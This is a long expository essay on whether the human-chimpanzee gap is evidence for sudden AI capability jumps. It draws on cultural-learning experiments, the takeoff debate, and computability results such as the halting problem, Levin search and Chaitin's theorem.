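Some of Henrich's best evidence comes from explorers who got into trouble in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin and 128 men sailed in two ships to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died. Inuit families had lived in the region for generations and knew how to find seals' breathing holes, make a harpoon that would hold a seal, and burn seal fat for heat. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island, learned from the Inuit, and survived.

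In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, and the explorers copied them. But raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers don't seem to have prepared it in the way that made it safe. Burke and Wills died. King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him until a rescue party arrived.

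These are selected stories without experimental controls. Some of Franklin's crew were sick, and more than a hundred hungry people might have struggled to live off that land even with Inuit skills. But the explorers and the local people had the same type of brain and different inherited knowledge, which is the comparison needed to test the third premise. The explorers were intelligent adults with months to think and strong reasons to try, but they didn't work out what local children grew up learning.

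### Experiments on learning from others

Animals also learn from one another, which raises the question of what human learning adds. In 2012 Lewis Dean and his colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* reports that longer sequences of actions earned better rewards. Sliding a door earned a poor reward, then pressing a button and sliding the door further earned a better one, and then turning a dial and sliding it further still earned the best.

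After 30 hours with the box, four of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the second stage and one had reached the third. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the children often imitated, taught and shared with one another, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did not. The experiment can't show which of these habits mattered most, because the children had all of them and could also talk.

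Chimpanzees may also see a better method and not adopt it. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get a food token from a box by a laborious method, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked, but most of those that had watched a skilled animal switched when the researchers made the old method much less efficient. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, tested 167 American children aged three to five and found that most who had learned an inefficient solution moved to a better one after seeing it. Chimpanzees' reluctance to change may therefore hold back their culture even when they can learn the improvement.

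Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested whether 66 chimpanzees in two groups could learn a skill that they had failed to invent. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. All the materials were available for three months, and no chimpanzee solved the problem. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

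*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges et al., 2024) used a harder task than earlier bee experiments, because some untrained bees had solved the earlier tasks by themselves. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push one tab out of the way and then a second, with no reward for the first push. Untrained colonies had the box for up to 24 days and never opened it. The researchers could train bees to do it only by adding a temporary reward for the first push. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a trained partner, without the extra reward.

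These results suggest that humans are probably not the only species that can learn what they failed to invent. They leave open whether a chimpanzee could ever have invented the peanut trick. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which five chimpanzees tested alone invented part of a tool-making sequence. Some animals in a group without a trained demonstrator eventually discovered the whole sequence. Chimpanzees that fail to invent something in three months may therefore just not have had the right accident yet.

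In both of the 2024 experiments, humans invented the skill and the animals only had to pass it on. Culture accumulates only if members of the group also improve a skill and others copy the improvement. Wild chimpanzees may have done this to a small extent. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports that the primatologist Christophe Boesch, after more than 30 years of field studies, sees signs of accumulated improvements in how chimpanzees crack nuts, gather honey and fish for termites. He infers these improvements from differences between sites, and nobody has recorded them as they happened.

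### What culture requires of a brain

Culture cannot be the whole explanation either, since chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years and have accumulated little. Yudkowsky imagines connecting chimpanzees' brains so that each could transfer its skills directly to the others, and has an imagined objector say that they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. This is an intuition about an experiment nobody has done, but it is plausible that a group cannot store an idea that none of its members can grasp.

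In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that technological civilisation depends on huge numbers of people working together, but notes that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. These hunter-gatherers have complex language, make elaborate tools and plan far ahead. Chimpanzees and dolphins do not reach the same level even after intensive training by humans. Nor do ants, although they live in large, well-ordered societies.

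The isolated bands show that people can do more than other apes without cities or a large population. They don't show what people can do without culture, because even a band of thirty has a language and techniques inherited from many generations. Bostrom's point about trained animals is more useful here. Performance drops when animals without human brains get good teaching, and it also drops when people, like Henrich's explorers, lose access to that teaching. A good explanation therefore has to include both the brain and the teaching.

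A simple calculation shows how a small difference between individuals could lead to a large difference in culture. Suppose each person who has a skill passes it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. The average number of people who have the skill before the chain breaks, including its inventor, is

1 + *p* + *p*² + ... = 1 / (1 − *p*).

If each person has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for 10 people on average. At 95 percent it lasts for 20, and at 99 percent for 100. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the 90 and 95 percent figures to explain why culture might suddenly become much more valuable as a species gets better at learning. People have more chances to improve a skill that survives longer.

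If something like this happened, the conclusion of the argument from the chimpanzee gap could be true even though its third premise is false. A small improvement in learning would have produced a very large gain, but only over many generations and across a group. The calculation leaves out the large differences in how easy skills are to copy. People may be able to reliably teach each other to catch a fish long before they can do the same for building a boat, so the total number of skills might rise gradually even if each one becomes secure quite abruptly.

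Culture may also have improved the brain. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, when animals have many chances to learn from others, selection favors better learning, which also helps them solve problems alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary. They gave each of 33 animals up to seven physical problems in nine European zoos, where both species had grown up in similar conditions.

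The odds that a Sumatran orangutan would solve a problem were more than six times those of a Bornean one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a Bornean orangutan had a 50 percent chance, a Sumatran one would have at least 86 percent. The Sumatran orangutans were also more cautious and less likely to hit or bite the equipment, which may explain part of their lead.

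The result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from only two species, whose histories may differ in other ways. One Bornean subspecies also has a brain about 14 percent smaller than the Sumatran average, and the zoos' breeding programme does not distinguish between the Bornean subspecies. If the hypothesis is right, brains and culture would each have contributed to the other, so treating them as separate causes of human success is a mistake.

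### Whether evolution was selecting for technology

Both culture and a change in natural selection challenge the third premise. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the argument about natural selection in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), part of a debate about whether AI systems will improve gradually or in a sudden jump. Yudkowsky had used the chimpanzee gap as evidence that a sudden jump was possible.

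Christiano replied that natural selection had not favoured chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities have little to do with how a chimpanzee survives, so fairly simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at them. Natural selection doesn't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on their knowledge, even when their group would benefit greatly. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals survive and reproduce, they could improve quickly. On this account, the jump from chimpanzees to humans reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for, and is very little evidence of how much capability each gain in intelligence brings.

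Alexander compares this to a company that spent years designing excellent products but has no sales department. When it creates one, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units, though the products have barely changed. Christiano expects AI developers to behave differently, because they want useful systems from the start and so have reason to make any simple change that would help.

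Ngo accepts that this could be right but is far from convinced. He considers three explanations of why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Such skills are not very useful to a species without near-human thinking and social skills (40 percent).
- They would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour them (45 percent).
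- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15 percent).

The second explanation fits Christiano's account best. A speaker gains from language only if there is a listener who trusts them. But Ngo points out that animals have evolved other kinds of helpful behaviour despite similar problems, perhaps by helping their relatives first. If a little culture would have been so valuable to chimpanzees, it is odd that it never developed far. However, he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of selective breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, though it would provide direct evidence on the disagreement.

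Ngo also doubts that people building AI would avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised an early version of them. He suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different objection. If evolution's small changes led to a sudden rise in capability, some small changes in design must have very large effects, whatever natural selection was favouring at the time. A commenter replies on Christiano's behalf that intelligence may have improved steadily once selection began to favour it, and that this looks abrupt only compared with the long period before that. We can't settle the disagreement from the fossil record of brain size, which doesn't show how much each change added to what people could do.

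Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that natural selection favoured humans for chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, not for nuclear engineering, yet the resulting brains could also do physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Because natural selection adds genes slowly, he infers that a few changes to an ape's brain can open up many fields at once. Christiano's argument may explain the timing of the change, but not why humans also gained skills that selection never favoured.

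This is a good objection, though culture may account for part of that breadth. Yudkowsky says that building a nuclear plant took some "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". Writing and mathematical notation are probably examples. A brain that could learn from others and combine what it learned would not need a separate ability for metallurgy, since other people could develop metallurgy over centuries and teach it. Such a brain would still be more general than a chimpanzee's, but perhaps by less than a list of human achievements suggests. Christiano persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison as evidence about AI. That seems right, since the comparison is a single case with several plausible causes.

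### Individuals, pupils and societies

The argument from the chimpanzee gap also switches midway from the brain of one human to the achievements of billions. The gap between the species looks very different depending on whether we compare untaught individuals, taught individuals or whole societies.

An untaught person's achievements are fairly modest. They include finding the way home, keeping track of a few objects and using a stick to reach food, which chimpanzees can also do. It would be unethical to raise a child without teaching to find out what else they could do, but some deaf adults in Nicaragua provide a clue. They had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures that they and their families had invented, which is more than apes are known to do. Although they had jobs and used money, *Number without a language model* (2011) reported that they could not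 reliably match the exact size of a group of more than three objects. The study involved only four adults, but it suggests that even exact counting depends on words that somebody has to teach.

An individual who has been taught can do far more. Working alone, a pupil can solve an equation and an Inuit hunter can catch a seal. These are capabilities of one person, provided that the stated resources include years of instruction. Chimpanzees have learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9, but none has learned algebra so far, however much training it received. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is therefore much wider after teaching than before, and the difference between their brains seems to matter most in how much each can learn from teaching.

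Other achievements, such as building a spacecraft, are possible only for a society, because nobody would live long enough to learn and do all the work. Inventing algebra without any inherited mathematics may also be impossible in a single lifetime. Mathematicians in several civilisations took many centuries to develop the algebra that a pupil can now learn to use in a few years.

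## What it means to be unable to do a task with any time or resources

A person might be unable to invent algebra in one lifetime but might manage it in ten thousand years. So the claim that chimpanzees could not do algebra with any amount of time or help is much stronger than the claim that they have never done it, or that it would take them too long.

### Two claims about budgets

Suppose a woman counts aloud from 1, saying one whole number per second. With any time limit, some numbers will be too large for her to reach. In a day, for example, she gets only to 86,400. But she can reach any given whole number if she has long enough, and she gets to a million in under twelve days. She will never say "two and a half", however long she counts, because she says only whole numbers.

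Call any definite amount of resources a budget. The example separates two claims:

- For every budget, there is a task that the being cannot do with that budget.
- There is a task that the being cannot do with any budget.

If C(t, b) means that the being can do task t with budget b, logicians write the two claims as ∀b ∃t ¬C(t, b) and ∃t ∀b ¬C(t, b), where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not". They differ only in the order of ∀b and ∃t. In the first, the task may change as the budget grows, like the ever larger numbers that the woman can't reach in time. In the second, a single task must be impossible with every budget, as "two and a half" is.

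For any finite amount of time and resources, some task is too large to finish, such as a long enough multiplication. This is true of humans, computers and chimpanzees, so it doesn't help to compare them. The claim at issue is that there is a single task that a chimpanzee couldn't do with any amount of time and resources, but that a human could do with some finite amount. The claim requires that a human can do the task because some tasks are impossible for everyone, such as naming the largest prime number, which doesn't exist.

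Failing at a task on a very large budget is only weak evidence that a system could not do it with any amount of time or resources. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, mention capabilities that are currently beyond any AI model or group of models "even at very high compute budgets", but a larger budget might be enough. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

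They think more computing power could make new capabilities possible. Developers could use it to let models think for longer, run more of them together, train larger ones, or have AI systems help improve their successors. Giving a model more time is very different from replacing it with a better model, so "any resources" needs a more exact definition.

### Proving a theorem with five kinds of help

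The phrase can cover five kinds of help. From the strictest reading to the most generous, each adds something to the ones before:

1. *Unlimited time.* The being never ages or goes hungry, but has only its own memory.
2. *External memory.* It also has paper, or anything else on which it can leave marks and find them again.
3. *Copies.* Any number of equally able beings can work with it.
4. *Instruction.* An abler being can teach it.
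5. *Alteration.* It may change its own brain or make an abler successor.

"Unlimited" time or resources means as much as the being needs, but always a finite amount. With infinite time, the being could check every whole number and then report the result, which is impossible in any finite amount of time.

One example task is to prove that there is no largest prime number. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The proof is short. Multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Any prime that divides this number exactly must be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 gives 31, which is itself a missing prime.

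We could give this task to an adult human who can talk and count but has learned no other mathematics, and to an untrained adult chimpanzee. Each may answer in whatever form suits it. The human has an advantage because other people invented her counting words. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has given either species unlimited time.

| What the being may use | Human | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
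| Unlimited time | Possibly | No sign that it could |
| Also external memory | Probably | No sign that it could |
| Also copies | Yes | No sign that it could |
| Also instruction | Yes, within days | Depends on what counts as instruction |
| Also alteration or successors | Yes | Yes, if distant descendants count |

Given only time, the human would have to come up with the idea of a prime and remember what she had already tried. A mind with a fixed memory can be in only a limited number of states, so with enough time it will start repeating them. Paper removes that limit, and is essential for a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. But it doesn't help a chimpanzee that has no way of recording an idea.

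A being with unlimited time and good notes would gain little from a thousand copies of itself, because it could do their jobs one after another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book, similarly suggests that one fast mind can do anything that a comparable group can, except perhaps where the group benefits from a variety of knowledge and approaches. Companions might matter more to a chimpanzee that can't write, because they could remember things for one another. Yet chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years without doing any mathematics. Humans in groups did find the proof, which appears in Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC.

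Whether the chimpanzee could do the task becomes uncertain only once a more capable being is allowed to help. A teacher who explains what a number is gives a different kind of help from one who trains the chimpanzee to press the right keys in the right order.

### Twenty poodles

In the online post *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human or dog brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. He argued that any ordinary person with enough paper, time and patience could act as a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by following rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. If thinking is a form of computation, that person could carry out the steps of a superintelligent program.

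He then gave a tongue-in-cheek recipe for doing the same with twenty poodles. Trainers spend a few months teaching the dogs the machine's basic operations, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. Engineers copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer and run them there at high speed. The instructions are on the tape, so the dogs need not remember them. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the output is whatever most dogs choose, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The dogs might carry out a general learning method or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

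The poodles have speed, external memory, companions and instruction, and by following the program they would eventually print a proof about primes. But the trainers, the engineers and the author of the program contribute everything specific to mathematics. If the program simulated a genius, it would be natural to say that the genius had found the proof and that the poodles had served as the hardware.

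*Re: Genius dogs*, a reply by Hara Ra (1997), quotes another participant, Hal Finney, who had argued the opposite, that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. Bostrom and Finney could both be right, since Bostrom was writing about following a procedure and Finney about finding one. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference by imagining a monkey with an absurdly fast universal computer. The monkey may know that it wants unlimited bananas, but it has no idea how to use the computer to get them.

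People also disagree about whether humans can even follow the procedures. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) holds that humans cannot emulate some computer algorithms, while computers can run any algorithm that a human uses. With realistic time and resources, this claim is clearly correct. A person who carried out one operation per second would need about 32 years for a billion operations, which a computer can do in around a second. With unlimited time and paper, the main obstacle is error. One of the reading group's commenters thought people were too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine at all. Another replied that someone who gets 5 percent of operations wrong could organise the work so that it tolerates mistakes. One way is to vote, as the poodles do, though this fails if all the voters make the same mistake.

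### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The paper adds that slow hardware would not rule out a quality superintelligence, since a machine could think at human speed and still think far better than a human.

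Making minds faster or more numerous is close to giving them unlimited time or copies. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. Quality of thinking is harder to define. Bostrom suggests that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond faster minds or larger groups. Such problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that people could check separately, so nobody could divide up the work. He admits that we cannot clearly see which problems these are.

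A commenter in the reading group asks whether a quality superintelligence would be just a much faster human, if people can carry out any computation with enough paper. One reply is that improvements in speed and quality have observably different effects. Making a mind 10 percent faster shortens every task by about the same proportion, while giving it a better method may suddenly make a few tasks quick and leave most unchanged. This difference matters when time and resources are limited, but with no limits it matters only if a mind without the better method would never find it.

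Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do by its own thinking, from its indirect reach, which is everything it can eventually get done, including by first making an abler mind. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have equal indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. He thinks present-day humans also have the same indirect reach, assuming we can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

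This equality holds only on the most generous reading of "resources", which lets the fast mind make a successor. Otherwise it has to solve the problem itself, and nothing in the argument shows that it would. The fast mind must also be able to make an abler mind, not just be allowed to. A chimpanzee, for example, would not know where to start rewiring its own brain even if it were allowed to.

### Work done by a successor

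People sometimes credit a maker with what others do. An architect gets credit for a house she didn't build because her plans explain how it turned out. A chess champion's parents get no credit for his games, since they may not even know the rules. Engineers who build a theorem-proving AI fall somewhere in between, because they chose how to train it but may know nothing about the theorem it proves. Genewein and colleagues list several recent proofs and proposed proofs by AI systems, including one about the equations of fluid flow. Staff at the companies that built these systems got this work done, but that is different from being able to do it themselves.

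Indirect reach is the relevant measure for someone who only wants the theorem proved. It is a poor way to compare minds, because it can credit a being with almost anything. The common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans presumably did no mathematics, but its descendants include Euclid, who proved that there is no largest prime. Counting the work of descendants would mean that the ancestor could prove this too.

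Altering a living being is a less clear case than replacing it. Vinge allowed that cleverly rewiring his sped-up dog might help, but it is debatable whether it would still be the same dog. Ruling out all changes to the brain would go too far, because ordinary learning changes the brain. A workable rule is to allow whatever a being can learn with its existing means of learning, and to treat any change to those means as making a different being. A drug that doubled a pupil's memory would be a borderline case.

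### Producing, recognising and understanding

Even without a successor, a being may produce a right answer without showing any ability. Suppose a chimpanzee presses keys at random on a keyboard with 30 keys, and the shortest acceptable proof about primes is 200 characters long. The chance that any given sequence of 200 keystrokes matches that proof is about 1 in 10^295. With unlimited time the proof will almost certainly appear, although no real animal would live long enough.

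Being able to do a task should require more than producing the right text. A chimpanzee typing at random with unlimited time would eventually type a correct proof, but it would also type an enormous number of false proofs and pages of nonsense, and it would not know which page to hand in. If producing the text were enough, any being that can press keys could do every task with a written answer. Even a coin could, since heads and tails can encode letters. The claim that some tasks stay out of reach at any cost would then be false for an uninteresting reason.

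A fair test therefore also requires the being to recognise the right answer. Someone who can reliably check whether each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones needs no inspiration to find a proof, if one exists. She could write out every possible text in order of length and check each one. If she relied on a computer program to check them, she would not be recognising the answer herself. This method works only where checking is routine. A physicist who wrote out every possible theory would still need experiments to tell which was true.

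A clerk could confirm every line of the proof about primes without understanding why anyone would multiply the primes and add 1. A person who understands this step can explain it and often adapt it. For example, the primes 3, 7, 11 and 19 all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and a similar argument shows that there is no largest prime of this sort. Its first step is to multiply the listed primes together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1.

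The same gap can arise with proofs by AI systems. Genewein and colleagues mention that many recent ones are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A mathematician can then be confident that a theorem is true without understanding why.

Understanding is hard to test when time is unlimited. If an examiner asks the clerk to adapt the proof, she can go back to writing out every possible text until she finds one that passes. Her answers would be as good as those of someone who understood, but she would take far longer. To get evidence of understanding, the examiner has to limit the time for each answer or look at how she arrived at it. What a being can do with unlimited resources is therefore partly separate from what it can understand.

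### A question that evidence can address

Some tasks are impossible with any amount of time or resources, for reasons that have little to do with ability. A task may include a deadline, such as multiplying two large numbers within a second, so allowing more time would change the task. A task can also require waiting for events in the world, as Pinker pointed out about experiments. Other tasks allow only one attempt, such as guessing a stranger's PIN on the first try. A few depend on who does them. No human can become a chimpanzee's biological mother, and nobody can now be the first to climb Everest.

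Lack of motivation is harder to set aside, because it can look like lack of ability. A chimpanzee has no reason to care about prime numbers, and it may stop trying long before it reaches the limit of what it could learn. Bostrom's poodles need electric shocks to keep them working. A tester should count only real attempts and look for conditions that produce them, as Harding and Sharadin recommend for language models.

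Instruction also needs a limit. One possible rule is that teaching must end before anyone chooses the particular problem. This allows years of lessons but prevents the teacher from supplying the answer. The teacher could still supply a general procedure for the animal to follow blindly, as with the poodles, but then no poodle would recognise the proof when it appeared.

The question is whether there is a task that an ordinary human can do, and can recognise as done, with some finite amount of time, external memory, company and teaching, but that no chimpanzee could do with any finite amount of the same help. Neither may change its own means of learning or hand the work to a more capable being.

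No experiment can test every amount of time and resources. Researchers can increase one kind of help at a time and see whether performance keeps rising or levels off, but a plateau may end with the next increase. They can also study how the being does the task. Someone who knew the woman's counting method could be certain within a minute that she would never say "two and a half", which ten years of listening to her could not establish.

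## What the theory of computation proves about weaker and stronger machines

Computer scientists have proved that some simple machines will fail at certain tasks however long they run. They can prove this because they know every rule each machine follows, whereas nobody can describe a chimpanzee's brain completely enough to prove what it will never do. By contrast with these simple machines, a machine with unlimited memory and a suitable small set of rules can solve every problem that any known kind of computer can solve, if it has enough time.

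### A machine without a notebook

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no separate memory to write to. It reads a string one letter at a time, and a table gives its next state for each combination of current state and letter. It accepts the string if it ends in a state its designer marked as accepting. A turnstile works in much the same way, with "locked" and "unlocked" as its states and coins and pushes as its letters.

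A machine with three states can't accept every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb, and reject everything else. Since it has only three states, at least two of the strings a, aa, aaa and aaaa must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are aa and aaaa. The machine keeps nothing but its state, so if bb follows each string, it ends in the same state both times. It must therefore accept both aabb and aaaabb or reject both, and either way it is wrong about one of them.

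The same argument works for any other pair of counts, and a machine with a million states fails too once the strings are long enough. Computer scientists proved in 1959 that extra time doesn't help, even if the machine can go back and forth over the string as often as it likes, which makes this the clearest case of a task that no amount of time makes possible.

People without paper have the same kind of limit, but a brain has so many possible states that the limit hardly matters here. Someone who can count could compare a million a's with a million b's in her head, if she had the patience.

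### Adding a notebook

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described what is now called a Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol there, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state.

Such a machine can compare the number of a's and b's by crossing off one a, then one b, and returning for the next a. If both letters run out together, it accepts the string. It needs only a few states for strings of any length, because it keeps its record on the tape.

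The tape makes a difference only if the rules use it. A three-state machine that never writes is still a finite-state machine, however much blank tape it has. The crossing-off machine does write, but it can do only its one job. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps. The ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, is called computational universality. A universal machine can be simple. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses one with 15 states and two symbols, which means at most 30 rules.

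The claim that no machine can go further rests on the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns effective methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow and that, if followed without error, produces the result in a finite number of steps. Long multiplication is an example. Turing's thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything for which there is an effective method. Nobody can prove this, because "effective method" is an informal idea, but every known model of computation fits it. The converse is easy to establish, because a person can work through any Turing machine's program without insight or ingenuity, according to the same article.

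If the thesis is right, all universal machines can solve the same problems and differ only in how much time and memory they need. A machine with one tape may need the square of the number of steps that a machine with several tapes needs, so a million steps could become a trillion.

### The halting problem

Universal machines also have the same limits. The best known is that none of them can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year could stop the next day.

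Suppose a program called Predictor could always correctly determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Predictor's answer is "it stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, either answer from Predictor is wrong, so Predictor cannot exist. This proof holds regardless of the machine's speed or memory.

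The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not mean that there is some particular program for which nobody could ever find out. The limit also applies to people when they follow an effective method, so the halting problem can't serve as an example of a task that humans can do and chimpanzees can't.

### What "in principle" costs

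A patient person with enough paper could play perfect chess. She would list every legal position and mark as lost those in which the player to move is checkmated. She would then mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. She would go through the list repeatedly until no marks changed, and the unmarked positions would be draws. Programmers have done this for positions with up to seven pieces.

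Tromp's forum post *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* estimates the number of positions in the whole game of chess. Tromp sampled two million positions at random and had helpers determine which were legal. A related thread, *On the number of chess positions*, combines two samples and gives a margin of error of less than 1 percent. At one position a second, going through the list once would take about 1.5 × 10^37 years, or roughly 10^27 times the age of the universe. Writing a single letter for each position, with a thousand letters to a sheet, would use paper weighing about as much as a billion suns. *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP)* gives Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate as roughly 10^43 positions, which would still take 3 × 10^35 years to go through.

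A computer that checked a billion billion chess positions a second would need 1.5 × 10^19 years to check them all. Yet chess programs beat every human after looking at a tiny fraction of the positions, so we can infer little from exhaustive search about how much computation good play requires.

How much a faster machine helps depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. For example, if a lock has a row of switches and opens at only one setting, each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. With 40 switches, there are about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tries a million a second could try them all in under 13 days. A machine a thousand times faster could open a lock with 50 switches in about the same time, because ten more switches multiply the number of settings by 1,024. The table compares this with two slower kinds of growth, for a machine whose current limit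 is a problem of size 40.

| How the work grows | Size it can manage after a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | 40,000 |
| With the square of the size | About 1,265 |
| Doubling with each unit of size | About 50 |

A thousand copies of the original machine could also handle only about ten more switches. This arithmetic underlies Pinker's remark that a thousandfold speed-up achieves little in an exponentially large search. A better method can achieve much more, but none exists for the lock, because a wrong setting gives no clue to the right one. For many other problems that seem to require such a search, nobody has proved that no quicker method exists.

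### Trying every program

In the 1970s Leonid Levin found a search that uses extra computing time to make up for not having a good method. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding two factors of a 300-digit number, which takes one multiplication to check. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search, which runs every possible program at once, checks whatever each one prints, and stops at the first correct answer. A program that is *l* bits long gets a 2^(−*l*) share of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share.

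If a program *l* bits long can solve the problem, Levin's search will solve it too, in at most about 2^*l* times as long as it takes to run that program and check its answer. For a program of 100 bits, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so a job that the right program could do in one second might take the search 4 × 10^22 years. Most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text.

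Hutter designed a search that largely avoids this factor. It looks for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the fastest program it has found so far. On large enough problems, it takes no more than about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. It also works for problems whose answers are slow to check. But it has to find the proof first, and the time set aside for that doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length, which leads to figures Hutter calls "tremendous".

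Achille and Soatto (2025) use Levin's result to explain what learning is for in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. A system with unlimited time and a reliable way to check answers needs no knowledge, because it can try everything. Experience shortens the search. They prove that each bit of information that past data share with the solution can at best halve the search time. In the example above, if experience supplied 80 of the 100 bits, the search would take about 12 days.

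On this account, a knowledgeable mind and an ignorant one can solve the same checkable problems, though the ignorant one may take 2^80 times as long. Achille and Soatto therefore want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computing, since accuracy alone could come from brute force. This measure makes sense for proofs and puzzles, but they concede that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as a good answer, which trying everything can't remove.

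### A limit that new axioms can move

Some mathematical questions cannot be answered by a being with unlimited time unless it also gets new information. One example involves Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that there is a limit for any set of axioms and rules that proves only true statements and from which a computer could generate proofs. The system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above that limit, even though all but a finite number of strings do.

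Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs in order of length until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits, then prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms, the search procedure and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits altogether. If it found such a proof, a program of 10,000 bits would print a string that can only be printed by a program of more than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, and the program will search for ever.

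A new axiom can get past this limit. If you toss a coin two million times and record the results as a string of 0s and 1s, the string will almost certainly have a complexity of at least 1,999,980 bits. Fewer than one in a million strings of that length have a lower complexity, because there are too few shorter programs to produce more of them. The old axioms can't prove that the string is this complex, but adding that statement as an axiom makes it provable in one line. The new system has its own, higher limit.

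The mathematician got further because the coin supplied information that no amount of thinking would have produced. Chaitin's theorem doesn't favour people over machines here. Both can adopt new axioms, but the theorem gives neither a way to be certain that a new axiom is true.

### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

A machine that could never find an answer may still be able to check one. It can easily check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but other answers come without a short proof. If a much stronger machine reports that a puzzle has no solution, a weaker one may be unable to repeat the search. In the 1980s computer scientists developed interactive proofs, in which the weaker machine tests the claim with questions that the stronger machine cannot predict.

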